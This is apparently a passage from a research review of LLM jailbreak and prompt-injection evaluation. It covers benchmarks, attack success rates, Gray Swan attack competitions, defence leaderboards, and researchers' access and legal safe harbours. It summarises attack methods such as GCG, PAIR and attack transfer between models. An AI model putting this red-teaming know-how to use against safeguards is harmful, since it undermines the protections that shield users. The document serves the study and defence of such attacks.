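Average scores can be misleading because they depend on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark contains. GPT-4o's ASR on AgentDojo's Slack tasks was 92%, against 0% for the Paris goal. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall ASR, 8.5%, mostly because of tasks in which it operated a computer through screenshots, where its ASR was 16.2%. Three of the other models can't process images, so their totals exclude those tasks. The simplest remedy is to report each category separately. Researchers can also check what individual questions measure, as Ai2's *BenchMIRT* does for benchmarks in general.

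Finally, benchmarks need maintenance. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. We would expect this if researchers get more credit for publishing a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one, though the count alone can't prove it. Maintenance is also a lot of work. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing the faults of MLCommons' first safety benchmark for the next version. They also kept a list of known faults, including unfixed ones, that could give users a false sense of safety. The developers of any benchmark could publish such a list with little effort.

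### Why researchers still write their own code

Even when an attack takes only three lines of code to submit, many teams build their own test programs, often because they have to. A benchmark may not support the model, the kind of access or the defence that a paper is about. HarmBench, for instance, covers attacks through the prompt, so it was no use to people who study retraining. JailbreakBench deliberately doesn't standardise the code for attacks, because an adaptive attack has to differ from one defence to the next. Adding a method to someone else's framework also means learning its rules, which delays the first result.

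But most of the code these teams write is not specific to their method. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks in a common framework, shared code made up 82.5% of the average attack's program. Teams that write separate programs therefore repeat a lot of work on templates, sampling and judging, where small mistakes can shift an ASR by tens of points. It is sensible to write new code only for the attack or defence and use a toolbox such as AdversariaLLM for everything else. The imagined researcher could also run one old attack in both her own program and the toolbox. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, she should find out why before she tests anything new.

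### Automatic updates and hidden tests

Fang and colleagues say that attacks added by hand typically reach a benchmark weeks or months after publication, while their agents need about half an hour per attack. This largely solves the problem of missing attacks, at least for those that a paper describes well, but it doesn't keep the rest of the benchmark up to date. Their comparison used AdvBench, which contains many near-copies, and GPT-4o as the judge, which OpenAI controls. Even a faithful copy of last year's attack is also fixed, so it doesn't adapt to a new defence. AutoDojo addresses that weakness more directly by adapting the injections to the defence.

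Hidden tests are meant to stop developers from training on the questions. AILuminate keeps half of its prompts secret for the official test, so a system that does much better on the public half would look suspicious. The analysis of 17 capability benchmarks mentioned earlier provides some indirect evidence that secrecy matters, since open-weight models trailed further behind on private test data than on public data. But the private tests may also have differed in other ways.

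However, outsiders can't check a hidden set for faults. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that many supposedly harmful prompts were in fact harmless only because they had access to the prompts. Testing a proprietary model also means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so they don't stay entirely hidden. Hidden sets therefore need regular replacement too, and maintainers could publish the retired prompts so that others can look for faults.

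MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack in AILuminate's draft jailbreak test as in the ordinary safety test. However, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* leaves out the models' names. This is reasonable for an unfinished test, but buyers can't use the results to choose a product and researchers can't check them against their own.

### Public attack competitions

Competitions renew the attacks and the models at the same time. The security firm Gray Swan ran two large ones, with support from government institutes and AI companies:

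| | Agent Red Teaming, March and April 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Range across models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The ranges across models come from Gray Swan for the first competition and from Dziemian and colleagues for the second. The two overall rates are similar partly by coincidence, since the competitions used different tasks, models and rules. The first also included ordinary jailbreaks through the chat window, and most scenarios in the second required attacks to stay hidden.

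These percentages look small partly because they divide the successes by every attempt, including people's first experiments. In the second competition, participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, yet people broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A company that deploys an agent will care more about the 35% if attackers can keep trying. Neither figure predicts how often attacks succeed in practice, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger.

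Effort was also uneven. Participants could switch freely between models, and a few skilled people found a large share of the attacks. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate showed no clear link to the number of attackers. This makes the ranking fairly believable, at least where the gaps are large.

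Dziemian and colleagues then ran a fixed list of 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two additional ones, which changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the easiest model to break in the live competition, but on the fixed list it failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Gemini 3 Pro, one of the additional models, failed only 16% of the time. It may well be more robust, but nobody in the competition had attacked it, while the list included attacks developed on each of the original models. Any model added to a benchmark after its attacks were collected has the same advantage.

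How well attacks transfer also depends on which model they first broke. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A benchmark should therefore stay useful for longer if it collects attacks that have broken the most robust models available.

These are also the attacks that organisers are least willing to publish. Gray Swan released the test environment but only 95 attacks. All 95 were on Qwen, and none worked on any proprietary model. The companies received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full set for them. The team hopes to hold a new round every quarter, which would keep the benchmark current for as long as sponsors pay for it.

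### A leaderboard without a standard attack

RobustBench could rank image defences because AutoAttack was a dependable standard attack for the defences it admitted. JailbreakBench's website uses RobustBench's code, but no attack on language models has played AutoAttack's part. Its own results for Vicuna show why that matters:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
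|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Human-written template | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Human-written prompt with random search | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |

Erase-and-Check looks for harm in versions of the prompt with parts removed. If GCG were the standard attack, the filter would rank first with an attack success rate of 3%, followed by SmoothLLM with 4% and Erase-and-Check with 17%. If each defence is scored by the attack that did best against it, Erase-and-Check ranks first with 24%, followed by SmoothLLM with 73% and the filter with 90%. Even this second ranking is provisional, because the team reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model and did not adapt attacks to any of the three defences.

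Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops one given attack. Once a leaderboard names its standard attack, developers know which one to stop. Developers of image defences had the same incentive, but RobustBench could limit the problem by excluding types of defence that AutoAttack couldn't test fairly. A similar rule for language models would exclude filters and most other defences that companies use.

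One solution is to rank models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, as FAR.AI has done since July 2026 using the estimates described earlier. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking separates weak safeguards from strong ones, but it doesn't show which of the two strongest is better, because no attack in the test broke either. FAR.AI held some attacks back and calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

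A leaderboard of attacks is much easier to justify than one of defences. If all attacks face the same models with the same budget and judge, a high score shows that an attack works against those models, and nobody has to assume that the test was strong enough, as they would for a defence. For defences, the least misleading format is probably a running record of the highest ASR anyone has achieved against each one, with the date, the attacker's access and the budget. Scores could only get worse over time. A defence that nobody has attacked would rank first, so the list would also need to show how many teams have tried to break each defence and the budgets they used. The maintainers could start each entry with the common automated attack suggested earlier, but they would have to rerun it on older entries whenever they adopted a stronger attacker.

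## What academic and independent researchers can contribute

Universities and nonprofits built most of the benchmarks that robustness researchers use. But companies own the most widely used models, and they have far more computing power for attacking and defending them. Outside researchers therefore have to choose carefully what to work on.

### Two views of academia's role

Schwinn and colleagues, who work mostly at universities, advise academics to focus less on breaking the newest product and more on reliable findings about models anyone can study. They argue that academics lack the computing power to lead work on aligning large models, but are good at testing basic ideas in controlled settings, and that companies can then scale up those ideas. One of their two examples of such ideas, the Transformer design behind today's language models, is unconvincing because the 2017 paper that introduced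 it came mostly from Google.

They also argue that academics have better incentives. A model's developer has to balance robustness against usefulness, and a start-up that sells defences has a commercial interest in making them look good. Academics have neither problem, so they are as free to criticise as independent "white-hat" hackers.

Schwinn and colleagues also present the opposing view, that researchers have to study real systems because many threats arise in new applications and can't be formally defined in advance. Studying real systems is how people found flaws in a commercial image-matching algorithm, in tools meant to protect artists' work from AI, and in a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. The speed at which models improve is another argument against small-scale work.

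Rando and colleagues give another reason to study products. Companies increasingly add complicated, secret layers of defence to their models, which protect users but prevent rigorous testing. Rando and colleagues warn that keeping researchers away from other kinds of system has led to severe security breaches.

### What outsiders have achieved

The table gives one example of each of six kinds of contribution.

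| Contribution | Who made it | Access and resources | Did AI companies use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack: GCG, 2023 | A team led from Carnegie Mellon University | Weights of small open models, and about 20 minutes on an A100 processor per prompt | Some providers soon made their models resist it |
| Broken defences: twelve retested, 2025 | Staff of three AI companies, with university researchers and others | Mostly black-box access, unlimited computing and $20,000 in prizes | Their own staff did much of the work |
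| Judge audit: StrongREJECT, 2024 | A team led from the University of California, Berkeley | $2,500 for human ratings, and one small trained model | OpenAI tested o1 on its requests |
| Toolbox: AdversariaLLM, 2025 | A group at the Technical University of Munich | Open-weight models and enough computing for 3,000 GCG runs | Unknown, because anyone can use open code without saying so |
| Benchmark: AgentDojo, 2024 | A team led from ETH Zürich | Ordinary access to models, and no judge model | Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on it |
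| Flaws in products: Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 2026 | 464 participants in a Gray Swan contest | Black-box access to 13 models, and $40,000 in prizes | Companies received the attacks on their own models |

The judge audit and the AgentDojo benchmark are the best evidence for Schwinn and colleagues' view. Both were cheap by industry standards, and others can inspect the requests and the code. AgentDojo was still in use two years later.

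GCG supports both views, since developing it required open weights, but providers responded because it also worked on their products. The prompt-injection contest supports the opposing view more clearly, since nobody could have found those weaknesses without attacking the proprietary models themselves.

Academics did only part of the retest of twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues included researchers from Northeastern University and ETH Zürich alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the paper's list of contributions, one person at each company led the work on one of the three automated attacks. Two people from HackAPrompt, which runs attack competitions, organised the human contest, an idea they had proposed with Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich. People outside the companies therefore ran the part of the retest that succeeded in every scenario, and this contest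 depended more on prizes and participants than on computing.

Company staff can also be candid about their employers' products. The team reported an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% against Google's own Model Armor, one of the twelve defences it tested.

Based on this record, Schwinn and colleagues' advice is right for most small groups, because they can afford a careful audit or benchmark and companies use such work. But it would be a mistake for outsiders to stop testing products. Academics also have more commercial ties than the argument suggests. Many write papers with company staff, use credits donated by companies, or later take jobs in industry.

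### What stands in the way

Even modest experiments need a lot of computing time. Comparing two attacks that need as much compute as GCG on five small models, with 390 prompts each, would take about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight weeks, on a single A100. Schwinn and colleagues think many researchers lack both the resources and the incentive to re-evaluate other people's defences. Because reviewers tend to favour new attacks with higher scores, the group wants them to value comparability and reproducibility more.

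A researcher who tests a product may also lose access to it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the major providers' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, including jailbreaks. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material had accounts suspended repeatedly, without warning or refunds. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open new accounts.

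The evidence comes largely from the team's own experience and conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions were. The team notes that this evidence leaves out people who were too worried to start such research. Enforcement was often lax, for example at OpenAI, but researchers can't rely on that when their other projects depend on the same account.

Fear of suspension also affects what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, and to share findings only with close contacts. Harmless attack goals are often better for science, as Schwinn and colleagues argue, but if researchers choose them to avoid suspension, the most dangerous behaviour may get the least outside testing.

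In the United States, a company could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to jailbreaks, but companies have used the first against security researchers. OpenAI also accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper tested OpenAI's models for a copyright lawsuit.

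### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. These rules would typically require them to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and offers an appeal and reinstatement if it does.

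A company must not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from researchers whose findings it disliked. Anthropic's and Meta's existing policies had reserved this judgment for the company, though they mainly covered traditional security research such as finding ways into other people's accounts.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the team would make legal protection depend on how someone behaved. Anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose it. To prevent wrongful suspensions, universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their accounts. This would help professors more than researchers without an institution, who would depend more on the appeals process. When companies choose partners, they might also exclude organisations that criticise them.

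A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, CyberScoop reports. But getting a chatbot to write hate speech may not count as security research.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the exact scope remained unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them if someone else brings a legal claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls.

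The HackerOne announcement doesn't mention suspensions or appeals, so it is closer to the legal half of the proposal than the technical half. It names Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to adopt the safe harbour separately. The imagined researcher should check that a product's current policy covers jailbreaks before she tests it, and keep her other work on a separate account if the provider allows that.

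### How much access a tester needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that permission to query a model is not enough. A black-box tester can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper recommends two further kinds of access:

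- *White-box access* also lets the tester examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

Their argument that white-box attacks are more effective is weaker for language models than for image classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. The stronger reasons for deeper access are that it lets researchers fine-tune the model, test each layer separately and find out what the developer has already tried.

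*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, partly because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view. A tester who has the weights but not the product could miss a fault in the product's filters, so testers would ideally have access to both.

Companies worry that deeper access would let their models leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or work in a secure room under a legal agreement. They also want every audit to state what access the testers had, because finding nothing in a black-box test is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in a white-box test.

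### Where to report a flaw

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others, but each company has its own reporting channel. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Most systems collected the model's name but did not systematically collect its version or how the user had accessed it. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw.

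Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know these channels existed. Some flaws also fall outside a channel's scope. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three.

In response, they built a tool, also called FLARE-AI. The reporter's answers to a few questions determine which others appear, and only six fields are required. The tool then produces a standard report that the reporter can download or send to several developers and databases at once. By default it stores nothing centrally, since a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

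OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the tool, and several of the organisations consulted agreed to receive its reports. But the team hasn't yet tested whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further and proposes coordination centres that would send each report to everyone subscribed to a relevant tag. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model.

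### Who can test, and who can publish

By late 2026, the largest companies were giving a few outside organisations much more access. Anthropic had promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

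Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have often received only the finished model, shortly before release, but a model can do damage before then, while the company is using it internally. Safety also depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound.

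Governments have mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a testing framework in August. The framework covers what a model can do, not how well its safeguards resist attack. Companies have donated credits through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing with researchers. Companies and government institutes have also sponsored attack competitions. Outside researchers therefore depend for some of their funding on the companies whose models they test.

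The table compares the main kinds of tester. The entries are generalisations, and individual agreements vary.

| | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Full access to open-weight models, ordinary accounts for products | High, though some rely on company credits and co-authors | High on paper, but some fear suspension |
| Independent evaluators | Sometimes deep, by agreement | The company being tested usually chooses them | Depends on the agreement |
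| Government institutes | Sometimes models without their outer safeguards | Independent of companies, but not of their governments | They may withhold results for security or political reasons |
| Bounty hunters | Usually the public product | The company sets the rules and pays | Often allowed after disclosure, depending on the programme |

No group does best on every criterion. Those with the deepest access usually need the company's consent, while universities can publish most freely but often can't see how a product's defences work. Access programmes for academics don't fully solve this. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants in 2024, and that others sometimes got no answer.

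Evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the field's independence and its science. Publishing methods and data helps with both, because readers can then check a result without trusting the people who produced it. An evaluator inside the company can still run a bad test, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

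### Whether AI agents narrow the gap

AI agents make some of this work much faster. In Jailbreak Foundry, agents rebuilt a published attack in about half an hour, so a student can now compare a new attack with a dozen old ones without weeks of programming. Universities can also use agents to design new search algorithms. On an A100 running at half its top speed, one attack with Claudini's smaller compute budget would take about 11 minutes, and a hundred would take about 18 hours. Testing on more targets would take longer, and the agent's fees would be an additional cost.

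But companies can use the same agents with more compute and better models. The attacks on Gemini 4 Argon showed how much a stronger attacker model helps. Outside researchers may not be able to get that advantage even with more funding, because leading commercial models often refuse to help build attacks.

Agents therefore seem likely to narrow the gap in replication and routine testing but widen it in the search for the strongest attack. University researchers who develop defences will be able to rule out weak ideas sooner, but they will increasingly need a company or government institute to run the final test to support a claim that a defence resists the best attackers. Companies could reduce this dependence by giving approved researchers versions of their models that don't refuse to help develop attacks.

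### Projects ranked by the resources they need

This ranking runs from cheapest to most expensive. The costs come from studies described earlier where possible, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Project | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1. Recalculate a published ASR from saved responses and verdicts | A laptop and a few days |
| 2. Check whether a benchmark's "harmful" prompts really violate a usage policy | Several days of reading by two or more people |
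| 3. Retest a prompt-injection defence with the public version of the evolutionary search | Under $200 in model fees, plus time to adapt the attack |
| 4. Compare two attacks on one small open-weight model with 390 prompts | Up to 260 hours on an A100 if both cost as much as GCG |
| 5. Audit a judge on five attacks and four models | About $3,700 for ratings of 2,000 responses |
| 6. Maintain a toolbox or benchmark | Part of an engineer's time for several years |
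| 7. Run a public attack competition | $20,000 to $170,000 in prizes, plus staff and access to models |
| 8. Test each layer of a commercial product separately | The company's cooperation, which money alone can't buy |
| 9. Train a leading model to resist attacks | The resources of a large AI company |

A small research grant could cover any of the first five. The imagined researcher could begin with the first two, using papers she already cites. If she finds a serious error in a widely used prompt set or judge, correcting it could improve more results than another jailbreak would.
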